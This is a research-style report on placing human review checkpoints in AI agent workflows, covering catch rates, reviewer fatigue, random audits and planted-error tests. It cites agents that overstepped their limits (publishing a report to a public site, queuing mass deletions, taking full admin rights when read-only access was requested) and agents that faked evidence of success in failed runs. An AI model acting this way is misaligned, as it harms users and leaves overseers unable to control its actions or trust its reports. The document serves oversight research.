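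To find out whether people catch errors in a plan, researchers have to plant some. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) did this for AI-assisted writing, using some correct plans and some with a plausible error, such as the omission of an essential step. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people could correct an agent's plan before it ran, but not everyone noticed the errors. The researchers warn that a plan can be convincing and wrong, which makes its bad steps easy to ignore. A plan checkpoint is therefore a good place to correct misunderstandings, but a weaker one for finding omissions unless the overseer has a list of requirements to compare the plan with.

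### Handoffs between agents

An error can also enter when one agent passes work to another. In 10 of the 59 runs from one system, CaptainAgent, the managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task, so the team never saw the real question. A reviewer would not have found the error by checking the user's request, and might have seen no problem when comparing the team's work with the instructions it received.

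Many errors also spread at handoffs, when one agent acts on another's false claim. Reviewing the message before the second agent acts on it could stop the error, but the reviewer needs to see the evidence behind the claim too.

Nobody can examine every handoff in a workflow with hundreds of subagents. The instructions are easier to check than the replies, because a program often sends every subagent the same instruction and changes only the file name. The developer auditing 100 route handlers could check that one instruction against the original request. A program could reject any replies that arrived without evidence, and the developer could concentrate on the handoff from the audit to the repairs.

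Meta uses checkpoints of this larger kind. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that looks for improvements to the models that rank advertisements. It proposes ideas, chooses which to try, runs experiments and analyses the results. At the end of each stage, an engineer can approve the work, ask for changes or end the session. The researchers want to limit how far one bad decision can spread, for example by catching invented code before an expensive training run. They report that the system's proposals passed human review much more often than those from the previous process, but not how many errors the checkpoints caught. Checkpoints suit this work because it has few stages and mistakes are costly.

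Salerno and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only the end result, because one early error could force them to start again. That is a good reason to put a check before a long or expensive stage, even if everything in that stage can be undone.

### Irreversible and external actions

If the overseer can't find an error at its origin, the last chance to prevent its harm is just before an action that nobody can undo. Such actions are rare enough for the overseer to review each one. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found 1,148 hard-to-undo commands in SWE-chat, which was 0.3% of the 355,942 actions, or about one for every five sessions in which the agent took any action. Their search covered commands that overwrite a project's shared history, discard uncommitted changes or delete a folder and its contents.

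Outside coding, the share may be somewhat higher. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude judged each call individually, without seeing the longer sequence of work. A workflow with 10,000 actions would produce about 32 prompts at the coding rate and 80 at the API rate. Eighty prompts is enough to be a concern, because testers in Anthropic's approval experiment rarely refused dangerous commands after 50 prompts.

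The shorter list is also a poor guide to harm. Some of its 1,148 commands were probably safe, such as deleting a temporary folder that the agent had just created. More importantly, a list of destructive commands misses many actions that can do serious damage. Anthropic describes three that auto mode stopped inside the company:

- After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
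- Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running software and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.
- When an employee asked for read-only access to billing information, Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

These can all happen without any of the three kinds of command that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich searched for. Publishing a report adds a file rather than deleting one. An administrator can withdraw an excessive permission but can't undo what someone did with it in the meantime. The renamed chat account would not have matched any of the three kinds either.

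Classifying actions by their consequences covers more of these harms than a list of destructive commands does. Yan used four categories in an experiment on approving an agent's actions: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. In one example of the last category, an agent read the user's bank activity to help with a travel budget. A list of destructive commands would omit this action because reading changes nothing. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) also lists permission changes and the handling of passwords and other credentials.

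The drawback is that broader categories produce more prompts. In Yan's experiment, 13 of the agent's 18 actions fell into at least one of the four categories. The share would probably be smaller in an ordinary coding workflow, but an agent that manages someone's email could need approval for almost everything useful it does.

Deciding some cases in advance can reduce the number of approval requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends letting low-risk actions proceed, asking about risky ones and prohibiting others. For example, auto mode's classifier should never approve sending secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

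Another way to stop errors is to make the action reversible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* recommends drafts, trial runs and recycle bins where the task permits them. If an agent saves 40 emails as drafts, the user can review them together before sending any. This makes the final checkpoint more useful because the user can still catch a mistake before it takes effect.

Requiring approval before an irreversible action may prevent the harm without correcting the error. If an agent proposes deleting a folder because it has misidentified the files as duplicates, refusing the deletion saves the files, but the agent may still report them as duplicates or leave them out of its analysis. The overseer therefore has to consider why the agent proposed the action as well as whether to allow it.

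### Final delivery

By the end of a run, every error has entered, but an overseer who tests the result may still be able to prevent harm. Of the 95 failed runs, 72 ended with a wrong output, and in 92 the agents had not changed any shared or outside system. A person who recognised the wrong answer could have discarded it, losing the time spent on the run but preventing further harm. Because so few failed runs involved changes to such systems, the analysis provides almost no evidence about the runs where a checkpoint before an external action would matter most.

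The developer's route audit is similar if the repairs stay in a separate copy of the code. A final test of every route at delivery could then find a missing check before the code reaches customers. If the workflow instead released each repair as soon as a subagent finished it, attackers could exploit a mistake before the test found it.

The final check should examine the product rather than the agent's report, which is particularly unreliable once the work has gone wrong. Zhao and colleagues found that agents supported a false claim of success with fabricated evidence in 26% of failed runs. In 84% of those cases, the fabrication began at or after the point where the agent could no longer recover.

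Sometimes the final answer doesn't come from an agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* ran a simple text search on all 58 runs of one system in its main collection and found 25 in which a content filter had stopped the orchestrator and the surrounding software had printed an answer anyway. Because the count comes from a text search, it doesn't depend on Claude's annotation. The traces contained the crashes, but a user reading only the answer would have had no reason to suspect one.

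### Where people place checkpoints now

Organisations that regularly use agents have mostly let them run only a few steps between checkpoints. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed agent builders between July and October 2025. Sixty respondents reported how many steps their deployed or pilot system runs before a person intervenes. Of these systems, 68% run at most ten steps and 47% run fewer than five.

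Besides safety, teams interviewed gave as reasons the difficulty of the problems, the unpredictability of agents' plans and the need for quick responses. Many designed their systems to avoid dangerous actions. One team's agent, for example, could write bug reports but not change the live system. Some products for outside customers required human approval at critical steps. The researchers recruited largely through AI events and their own networks, and they warn against treating the figures as fixed estimates. Agents can also work for longer now than they could in 2025.

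Published automations rarely include an approval step. n8n is a platform where people connect AI models to services such as email, messaging and databases, and users share their designs as templates. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examined 6,003 of these templates and found that 167 (2.8%) put human approval between a model's output and an external action, while 4,101 (68%) let the output reach an external action without it. So about 4% of the templates where a model's output could reach an external action had a human checkpoint.

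That is strong evidence about the templates but weaker evidence about how companies work. Many templates are demonstrations, and an organisation may add an approval step before using one. The search could also miss a person who checks the result somewhere else. Tang and colleagues point out that saving an email as a draft leaves the user in control. On Anthropic's API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person in the loop in some way, but that is a much looser standard than requiring approval before an external action.

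One of the n8n templates specifies what happens when a reviewer doesn't respond, which is easy to forget when adding a checkpoint. A model prepares content, and the workflow asks a person to approve it by Slack or email. Approval publishes the content and rejection stops it. If nobody answers in time, the workflow passes the request to a manager instead of treating silence as consent.

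## How can checkpoints be chosen by calculation?

An overseer with half an hour to review a workflow of a thousand steps can estimate how valuable it would be to review each step, and spend the time on the most valuable ones. These estimates are often rough, but they can still show that a routine review is a waste of time, or that a step nobody usually checks deserves most of the half hour.

### The value of reviewing one step

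In decision theory, the value of information is the average improvement in a decision that comes from learning something before making it. Information that could not change the decision has no value. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents that are unsure what a user wants. The agent asks a question only if the expected improvement in the result outweighs the demand on the user's attention. In tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this method worked at least as well as the best hand-tuned rules.

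A review of an agent's step is also a way of buying information. The formula below combines value-of-information theory with the catch rate and the false rejection rate. It is a synthesis, not an established result from a single study:

*V* = *p* × *L* × *a* × *c* − *t* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *w*

- *p* is the chance that the step contains a harmful error.
- *L* is the loss if nobody stops the error.
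- *a* is the share of that loss that a review could still avoid.
- *c* is the catch rate.
- *t* is the time the review takes.
- *f* is the false rejection rate.
- *w* is the cost of sending back sound work.

Suppose an agent asks permission to widen its access to a company's cloud account, and *L*, *t* and *w* are in minutes of working time. The request has a 2% chance of being a harmful mistake that would take 6,000 minutes (100 hours) to clean up. The reviewer catches half of such mistakes, and catching one beforehand could avoid 90% of the loss. The expected saving is 0.02 × 6,000 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 54 minutes. The review itself takes 5 minutes. If the reviewer also rejects 10% of sound requests, and each of these rejections wastes 20 minutes, that uses about 2 more minutes on average. The net saving is about 47 minutes.

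If the reviewer looks at the same request a day later, when only 10% of the loss is still avoidable, the expected saving falls to 6 minutes, which is slightly less time than the review takes.

Some losses can't be expressed in minutes. A developer who would never accept a leak of medical records should review every action that could cause one, rather than make up a number of minutes for the loss.

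### Risk is not enough

Many oversight systems leave out *a* and ask for help whenever an agent seems likely to fail. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested the consequences in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents do chores through text commands. Among situations where a model estimated the risk of failure at above 0.7, handing the task to an expert was the best choice in 46%, and giving up was best in 48% because a handover would not have been worthwhile. The two kinds of situation had similar risk scores, so no threshold on the score could separate them. Making the scores more accurate as probabilities would not help either, because it leaves their order unchanged.

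The researchers then trained monitors that were identical except for what they predicted. Average regret, the gap between the result of a monitor's choice and that of the best available choice, was 0.51 for a monitor that predicted failure and 0.09 for one that predicted how well a handover would turn out. In a further test on 300 new tasks, the stronger model GPT-5.4 took over when asked. A controller trained on the results of handovers called for help in 35% of tasks and succeeded in 45%, while the system that relied on failure risk called for help in 48% and succeeded in 37%.

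The helpers in these tests were programs, the agents were small models, and the gains were small on two sets of reasoning problems. But the principle also applies to human reviewers. A step that is almost certainly wrong may not be worth reviewing if it is too late for a review to save anything, though the overseer may still want to stop the run.

Estimating *a* is hard because ordinary logs don't show what would have happened if someone had stepped in. Zhang and colleagues solved this by replaying each run to the same point and trying every option from there. A developer could do the same in a sandbox, but not with an email that has already gone to a customer. As a rough guide, *a* is usually larger near the start of a run, where *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found most faults.

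### Choosing under a time limit

If the overseer has a fixed amount of time, the task is to find the set of reviews that saves the most within it. Daull, Bellot and colleagues (2025), in *A Flexible Multi-Agent LLM-Human Framework for Fast Human Validated Tool Building*, state this for a system in which four AI agents write software tools with occasional human guidance. They maximise

*S*₁*X*₁ + *S*₂*X*₂ + … + *S*ₙ*X*ₙ

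subject to

*t*₁*X*₁ + *t*₂*X*₂ + … + *t*ₙ*X*ₙ ≤ *T*.

*S* is the predicted benefit of an intervention, *t* is the time it takes and *T* is the total time available. *X* is 1 if the person intervenes and 0 if not. A person can intervene only where the system has raised a flag, and in practice the researchers set those flags by hand or with simple rules.

The table applies this to the developer's route audit, using invented numbers. The saving is calculated with the earlier formula but without subtracting review time, since the developer will spend the full half hour anyway.

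| Review | Minutes needed | Expected saving in minutes | Saving per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction sent to all 100 subagents | 5 | 60 | 12 |
| A request for wider access | 5 | 52 | 10.4 |
| The result of testing every route | 20 | 160 | 8 |
| The plan | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| One subagent's edit | 10 | 6 | 0.6 |

With 30 minutes, the developer can do the top three on the list, saving 272 minutes. Working down the list doesn't always save the most time, though. With 25 minutes, the developer would do the top two, find that the route test no longer fits, and review the plan instead, saving 152 minutes in total. Reviewing just the instruction and the route test would save 220. When the list is short, a program can compare the combinations.

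The savings also overlap. If the instruction to the subagents omits the administrator pages, reviewing it early could prevent an error that the route test would otherwise catch. Adding the two savings counts that error twice, so the developer should re-estimate the remaining savings after choosing each review.

Choosing checkpoints by calculation can work worse than a simple limit if the estimates are poor. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) compared agents that had a fixed budget of questions for the user with a version of Dong and colleagues' method. With about the same number of questions and equal demands on the user's attention, the fixed-budget agents scored 4.6 points higher. The method's estimates of the value of the questions asked did not correlate with the values the study's judge assigned. The method estimated how much an answer would reduce uncertainty about the user's meaning, not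 how much it would improve the result.

### When each review tires the reviewer

The formula treats reviews as separate, but a tired reviewer catches less, so each extra review can lower the value of those that follow. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this as

*r*(*l*) = max(*r*ₘᵢₙ, 1 − slope × max(0, *l* − *C*)).

Here *r*(*l*) is the chance that a reviewer who has already done *l* reviews catches a dangerous action. *C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before tiring, and *r*ₘᵢₙ is their lowest possible catch rate. Turan sets the slope at 0.02 and the minimum at 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action for the first 25 reviews. Their catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20% after 65 reviews and stays there.

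In the simulation, a program assigns a risk score to each of 125 actions by a coding agent. Actions that score above a threshold go to the reviewer, and the rest run without review.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
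| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing less is safer in this simulation because harmless actions use up attention that the reviewer needs for dangerous ones. Fatigue alone would not have this effect, since even the most tired reviewer in the model catches a fifth of the dangerous actions they see, which is better than letting all of them run. An overseer who audits finished work can therefore review the riskiest items first, while they are least tired. That is harder with permission prompts, because the agent is waiting and the reviewer has to take them roughly in the order they arrive.

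Turan states that this result describes a model, not people. The fatigue curve is an assumption, and it is largely why the optimum falls below full review. The 125 actions are a small, deliberately difficult set, and Turan alone labelled them, marking 83 as dangerous. To test how much such labels depend on the rater, Turan had three AI personas rate the same actions. The cautious one considered 45 safe and the pragmatic one 87. Agreement among the three was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but AI personas may disagree more or less than people do. In the model, the reviewer also misses nothing at first, so the percentages of dangerous actions that pass are probably too low for real people reviewing actions this difficult.

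The idea of planning around fatigue comes from earlier work on dividing cases between people and AI. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a person's performance as rising while they warm up and then falling as they tire. The software tracks how many cases the person has handled and keeps the total within set limits. It classified images more accurately than methods that assume people's performance stays constant. The people in these tests were also simulated, and they could not recover by taking a break.

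An overseer can account for fatigue in the value formula by subtracting the harm each review does to later ones. Suppose one more review would lower the catch rate of each of 20 later reviews by two percentage points, and each of those reviews protects against an expected avoidable loss (*p* × *L* × *a*) of 30 minutes. The extra review then adds an expected loss of 20 × 0.02 × 30, or 12 minutes, on top of the time it takes.

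### Three harmful actions among 300

Consider a workflow with 300 actions, 3 of them harmful. The developer catches 17% of the harmful actions in their first 50 reviews and 5% after that, roughly the rates of the testers in Anthropic's approval experiment. If the developer reviews everything, an average of 0.5 harmful actions fall among the first 50 and 2.5 among the rest. The developer catches 0.5 × 0.17 + 2.5 × 0.05, or 0.21 of them. Other ways of choosing give these averages:

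| What the developer reviews | Harmful actions caught, of 3 |
|---|---|
| 30 actions at random | 0.05 |
| All 300, in the order they arrive | 0.21 |
| 30 actions that include 2 of the harmful ones | 0.34 |
| The same 30, followed by the other 270 | 0.40 |
| 30 actions that include all 3 harmful ones | 0.51 |
| 30 actions that include 2 harmful ones, with a catch rate of 60% | 1.20 |

Thirty well-chosen reviews catch more harmful actions than 300 reviews done in order of arrival, and they take a tenth of the work. Both results are poor, though, because even the 30 reviews catch an average of only 0.34 of the 3 harmful actions. Reviewing the other 270 as well adds just 0.06. Even with perfect selection, the developer would catch only about half of one harmful action on average, because they miss 83% of the harmful actions they see.

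Better evidence for each review makes a much larger difference. The 60% catch rate in the last row is an assumption, though it is close to what Yan's participants achieved with prompts that described each action in plain language. A developer might reach that rate by seeing the result of a trial run, with a list of the files a command would delete, instead of the command alone. If preparing this evidence left time for only 15 reviews, the developer would still catch 0.6 harmful actions on average, provided that one of the 15 was harmful and the catch rate rose to 60%. That is nearly three times as many as they would catch by reviewing all 300 actions from the command text alone.

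### Asking people what the AI can't predict

An overseer can also review only the parts where human judgement adds the most. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study, derives a rule for decisions that depend on several factors. An AI can easily assess every factor, but a person has time to assess only a few. The aim is to choose the factors that best predict the decision's outcome, such as the overall score that a scientific paper receives.

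The derivation starts by measuring a prediction's error as the square of its distance from the true outcome. The best possible prediction is then the average outcome given everything known, which here means the AI's assessments, *A*, and the chosen human assessments, *H*. The outcome, *Y*, still varies around that prediction, and the law of total variance splits its total variation into two parts:

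Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *A*, *H*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *A*, *H*]).

The first term on the right is the average error that remains, and the second is the variation that the prediction accounts for. Their total is the same whichever factors the person assesses, so the rule minimizes the remaining error by picking the factors that maximize the second term.

If the outcome depends on the assessments in a linear way, the rule becomes simpler. The AI's assessments are available anyway, so a human assessment adds only the part that they don't already predict, called the residual. For a single factor with one score, the value of asking a person is

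β² × Var(residual),

where β measures how strongly the residual predicts the outcome. A factor is worth a person's time if it matters to the outcome and the AI's assessment doesn't predict what the person would say.

A person's review adds the most where a program can't correct the AI's errors, which may not be where the AI is most often wrong. If an AI marks every set of tests exactly one point too high, a program can subtract the point and a person adds nothing. If it gives every plan 8 out of 10 while experts' scores range from 2 to 9, the experts add a lot. Suppose β, the weight on each point, is 1 for the tests and 0.5 for the plan, and the residual variances are 0.1 and 2. Asking about the plan is then worth 0.5² × 2 = 0.5 and asking about the tests is worth 1² × 0.1 = 0.1, even though a point on the tests counts for twice as much.

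Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. They divided each review into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and the strength of the evidence, and tried to predict the reviewers' average score for each paper. With GPT-5-mini as the AI, predictions from its assessments alone were off by an average of about 0.70 points on a ten-point scale. Adding human assessments of three aspects reduced the error to 0.475, slightly below the 0.481 from human assessments of all ten aspects without the AI. With two other models, the error using three human-assessed aspects was within 0.004 and 0.013 points of the error from the full human review.

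More obvious ways of choosing aspects did worse than the rule. With two aspects, picking those where the AI and the reviewers seemed likely to disagree gave errors 0.08 to 0.14 points larger. Picking aspects by importance alone was often worse than picking at random.

However, the researchers had a language model extract the assessments of each aspect from old reviews instead of asking reviewers for them, and the scores they were predicting came from the same reviews. A reviewer who disliked a paper would probably have criticised its evidence and given it a low score in the same review, which makes the score easier to predict. When the researchers used one person's review to predict the other reviewers' average, three aspects still gave about 89% to 95% of the improvement that all ten gave, so the finding doesn't depend entirely on this overlap. But the assessments were still extracted by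 a model, and the study measured agreement with past scores, not whether the decisions were good. It also didn't measure how much time reviewers would save, and they would still have to read the paper.

The rule chose evidence, originality and significance for every paper, so a fixed list of those three aspects would have done just as well. If agent workflows are similar, an organisation could use past reviews to write one short list of questions for people instead of calculating a new list for each run.

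The rule never chose ethics, because fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed it. A rule that learns from past variation can't detect the importance of a problem that rarely appears in the data. Tan and colleagues recommend deciding in advance that people will always assess such factors. For an agent workflow, these might include changes to permissions and anything that sends customer data outside the company.

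*VALG* (2026) describes a system of agents for machine learning theory research that divides the work similarly. Human experts choose which gaps in the literature to pursue and which theorem to try to prove, because these choices depend on open-ended judgements about research value. Once the theorem is fixed, separate AI reviewers check the proof's outline, overall feasibility and individual steps against set criteria.

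### Sending doubtful cases to a person

A simpler method is to have the agent state how confident it is in each result and send the doubtful ones to a person. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much review this would require. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Scale AI, gave 16 agent systems 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. They used half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system and tested it on the other half.

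The reliability of the agent and the reviewer together is

*R* = *u* × *s* + (1 − *u*) × *h*,

where *u* is the share of results that nobody reviews, *s* is the share of those that are right, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that end with the right answer. The researchers did not have people review the cases. They assumed that *h* was 90%.

The reliability target was 76%, and a system qualified only if it cleared that target even at the lower end of the statistical margin of error.

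| System | Right when working alone | Sent to a person | Estimated reliability with review | Qualified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | No |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | Only with full review |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review. Its confidence was a poorer guide to its errors. The table implies that about 84% of the answers Sonnet 5 kept were right, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's. Across the 16 systems, accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

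GLM-5.2 was the most accurate of the four and needed the least review, but its estimate was below the target by so little that the difference could have been chance. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five confidence levels, so the researchers could not find a threshold that sent enough of its errors to review.

The share of cases that need review rises quickly with the reliability target. At a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to a person. No system could exceed 90% reliability because, as Xue, Chatrath and Zhu point out in *Introducing READY*, reliability can't be higher than the reviewer's accuracy. This limit holds as long as the unreviewed answers are less accurate than the reviewed ones, which was true throughout the study.

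Assuming that reviewers get 90% of cases right is optimistic for many kinds of review, particularly since they receive the cases the agent found hardest. Chatrath and colleagues therefore calculated the lowest human success rate at which each system would still qualify, which was about 68% for Sonnet 5 and 81% for GPT-5.4. If reviewers got 75% of cases right, Sonnet 5 would qualify with the same amount of review, but GPT-5.4 would not.

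A confidence threshold also treats all errors as equally serious unless it accounts for the size of the possible loss. An agent might be 95% sure that it can safely delete a customer database and 60% sure about the colour of a button, but the deletion still deserves the review. An orchestrator may also be confident only because a subagent gave it a false report.

### Reviewing at fixed intervals

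An overseer who can't tell which steps are risky can check after every so many steps. Frequent checks take up more time, and infrequent ones let an agent build on a mistake for longer. Suppose a check takes *t* minutes, each step has a chance *q* of going wrong, and redoing a step takes *m* minutes. With a check every *n* steps, the checks cost *t*/*n* minutes per step. An error wastes about *n*/2 steps before the next check, which costs *qmn*/2 minutes per step on average. The total is lowest when

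*n* = √(2*t* / (*qm*)).

If a check takes 2 minutes, errors occur in 2% of steps and a step takes a minute to redo, the best interval between checks is about 14 steps. For an agent that makes a quarter as many errors, the best interval is about 28 steps, which is only twice as long.

This assumes that every check finds the error. If each check finds it only half the time, more work goes to waste before someone notices, and the best interval drops to about 8 steps. But more frequent checks may tire the reviewer and lower the catch rate, which would favor a longer interval.

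*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) calculates checkpoint intervals that can vary within a task. The researchers first watched eight people deal with agents' mistakes. Someone who found a wrong result usually went back through the steps to find the first error, corrected it, and had the agent redo everything from there. The researchers' program estimates the time each of these activities takes and the chance that each step is right. It then works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints that minimise the total expected time.

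In an experiment with 48 people, these checkpoints reduced the average time to complete a task by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The tasks were filling a shopping cart, editing images and playing a cooking game, with a simulated agent whose errors the researchers had chosen. The result is good evidence for intermediate checks, but it doesn't show that calculated positions are better than evenly spaced ones, which the experiment didn't test. The model also assumes that people recognise an error when they check, but in the first study participants failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials.

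Even spacing has some theoretical support. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) examines how well someone can trace a failed result back to the step that caused it. In the model, evidence about an early step fades as later steps build on it. If each step preserves 85% of the evidence, only about 0.03% is left after 50 steps. When every step loses the same share, evenly spaced checkpoints protect best against the worst case, a bad step far from the next check. Checkpoints should be closer together around steps that lose more evidence than others. A workflow might need a check soon after 100 subagents' findings become a one-page summary, but could go longer without one while a single agent edits files and keeps a full log.

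Emadi's calculation is about learning which steps tend to cause failures. It doesn't measure how many errors a reviewer will catch in a particular run or account for how harmful each error would be. A checkpoint every 14 steps won't stop an agent from deleting a database at step 6, so the overseer still needs a separate rule for irreversible actions.

### Why some reviews should be random

All of these calculations depend on error rates that the overseer may not know, and reviewing only the steps that seem risky won't reveal them. Suppose a program flags 50 of 1,000 actions, and the developer reviews those and finds 10 errors. The program may have caught every error, or it may have missed another 100 among the other 950 actions. If the developer never checks any of those 950, the errors the program missed will go unnoticed until they cause visible harm.

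The developer can estimate how many errors the program misses by checking a random sample of the 950. If they check 60 and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%, which could still mean more than 40 errors. After 300 checks without an error, the limit is about 1%, or 9 errors. Both limits assume that the developer recognises every error in the sample. If they catch only half, the limits roughly double, so a small audit with good evidence can be more informative than a large one that the developer skims.

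A small random sample catches few errors, so the developer should spend most of the review time on the steps with the highest estimated value. The rest should go to randomly chosen steps, to improve the estimates for later runs. Five random reviews in one run reveal very little, but after 60 similar runs the developer will have 300.

Choosing actions at random is better than checking at fixed intervals if the work has a regular pattern. If each subagent takes ten actions and always finishes by running a test, a developer who checks every tenth action could see 100 tests and none of the edits.

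The developer can sample some actions at a higher rate than others. For example, they could review a random half of the flagged actions and a random 2% of the rest. Each error found among the flagged actions then represents about 2 errors in that group, and each error found among the rest represents about 50. One error in the 2% sample is weak evidence that there are exactly 50, but it is a good reason to review more actions of that kind.

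Tan and colleagues also recommend full human review of a random selection of cases, partly because the results provide new data for their rule. Choosing a confidence threshold requires similar data. Chatrath and colleagues could calculate how much review each system needed because they already had a correct answer for every case. They require another test on new cases if the overseer adjusts the threshold after seeing the results, and a full rerun if the agent, its tools or the kind of work changes materially. A developer who switches models should likewise stop relying on the old error rates until a new random sample supports them.

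## How can an organisation tell whether its reviews are real?

The calculations for choosing checkpoints all depend on a catch rate, which an organisation can't work out from its approval log. The log shows which actions reviewers stopped, but not how many errors they let through. To measure the catch rate directly, the organisation has to know beforehand which items are wrong, which it can ensure by planting the errors itself.

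### Signs of rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping means approving something without an evaluation that could have led to refusal. The data that organisations already collect can sometimes reveal rubber-stamping but can't rule it out.

The approval rate is a weak sign of whether reviews are real when most actions are harmless. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews is little better, since reviewers of finished code felt nearly as sure when they missed an error as when they found one.

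Decision time is more useful, but only when it is very short. At an average reading speed, 1,200 words of changes take about five minutes to read, so a developer who approves them after ten seconds can't have read them. One who approves after five minutes may have read every line or may have been doing something else. Reviewers could also easily meet a required minimum time by waiting before they click.

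Looking at what reviewers do before they decide can help. A reviewer who never opens the supporting evidence, or who spends four seconds on every request whether it reads a file or widens access to a cloud account, is probably not evaluating much. People may also turn off approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. These signs all justify a closer look, but some have innocent explanations, such as working in a sandbox, and none measures what share of problems reviewers catch.

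### How to plant errors

A planted-error test inserts known errors into the items people review and counts how many they stop. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers was a simple version. An organisation could test its own staff during their ordinary work, which would avoid the objection that Anthropic's testers had nothing to lose.

The planted errors should resemble the ones its agents make, so past incidents are a good source. For the route audit, they might include a handler that imports the authentication module but never uses it, a report that claims a test ran when it didn't, and a list of findings with one file missing. Variety matters because some errors are much harder to find than others. Reviewers would look far better in a test with only the billing defect from the silent-defect experiment than in one with only the timetable defect.

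Approving a planted error must do no harm. For a permission prompt, it is enough to change only the displayed text, as Anthropic did. For finished code, the organisation can put the defect in a separate copy that its release process can't reach. Once the reviewer has decided, the software should reveal the planted error and present the original for a decision. Otherwise the reviewer might think they had checked the original when they had seen only the altered version.

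The test also needs items carefully confirmed to be sound, to measure how often reviewers reject good work. This false rejection rate helps to explain why the share of errors they catch changes over a session. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of planted errors early in a session and 40% later, while their false rejection rate falls from 10% to 4%. Their sensitivity, *d′*, is about 1.5 both times, so they can tell good work from bad about as well as before but have become more reluctant to reject anything. If the false rejection rate had stayed at 10%, *d′* would have fallen to about 1.0, which would suggest that they had become worse at telling the two apart.

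To learn how review load affects people, the organisation should plant errors at random points in each reviewer's sessions and record how many items the reviewer has already judged when each error appears. It can then compare how well the same person catches errors early and late in a session, which Anthropic's experiment could not do.

### What airports have learned

Airports around the world already use a test like this, called threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A security officer who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately reveals whether it had added one. If it had, the officer examines the bag again without the added image. Airports use the results to measure officers' performance, and hope to improve it by showing them threats more often and giving them regular feedback.

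Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They compared officers' scores on these threats with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected threats had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

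Officers caught 79% of the items in the covert tests, though, a lower rate than for the projected threats, which were easier to find. A planted-error score can therefore work well for comparing reviewers or tracking a team over time, even if it overstates how many real errors they catch.

Part of the problem is that planted threats can look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 officers examine 600 images with and without the projected threat. In about one image in six, the threat was at an implausible angle to the objects around it, which made it easier to spot. But the researchers estimated that removing this flaw would lower the detection rate by only about one percentage point. Leaving out the images of simple, uncluttered bags lowered it by about ten points.

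If the same is true of software, where an organisation plants an error matters more than whether the error looks perfectly natural. Planting a missing check in a ten-line file could make reviewers seem much better than they are at finding one among 100 edited files. The organisation also has to keep writing new errors. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, detection rates rose over the four years, and the researchers couldn't tell whether officers had improved or had learned to recognise the images.

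Airport data also support breaking results down by workload. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study of projected threats in which detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high.

Buser and colleagues had no usable data on false alarms, and a case from Italy shows why that matters. In 2013, a security company at an Italian airport began punishing guards who detected fewer than 80% of projected threats in a month, with unpaid extra hours or lower pay. The image library had also just changed to include many ordinary items, such as nail files. Guards responded by pressing the button for nearly every bag. This protected their scores but lengthened the queues, and the scores no longer measured how well the guards could recognise a threat. The company dropped the penalties after the guards complained to the labour inspectorate, but the habit continued.

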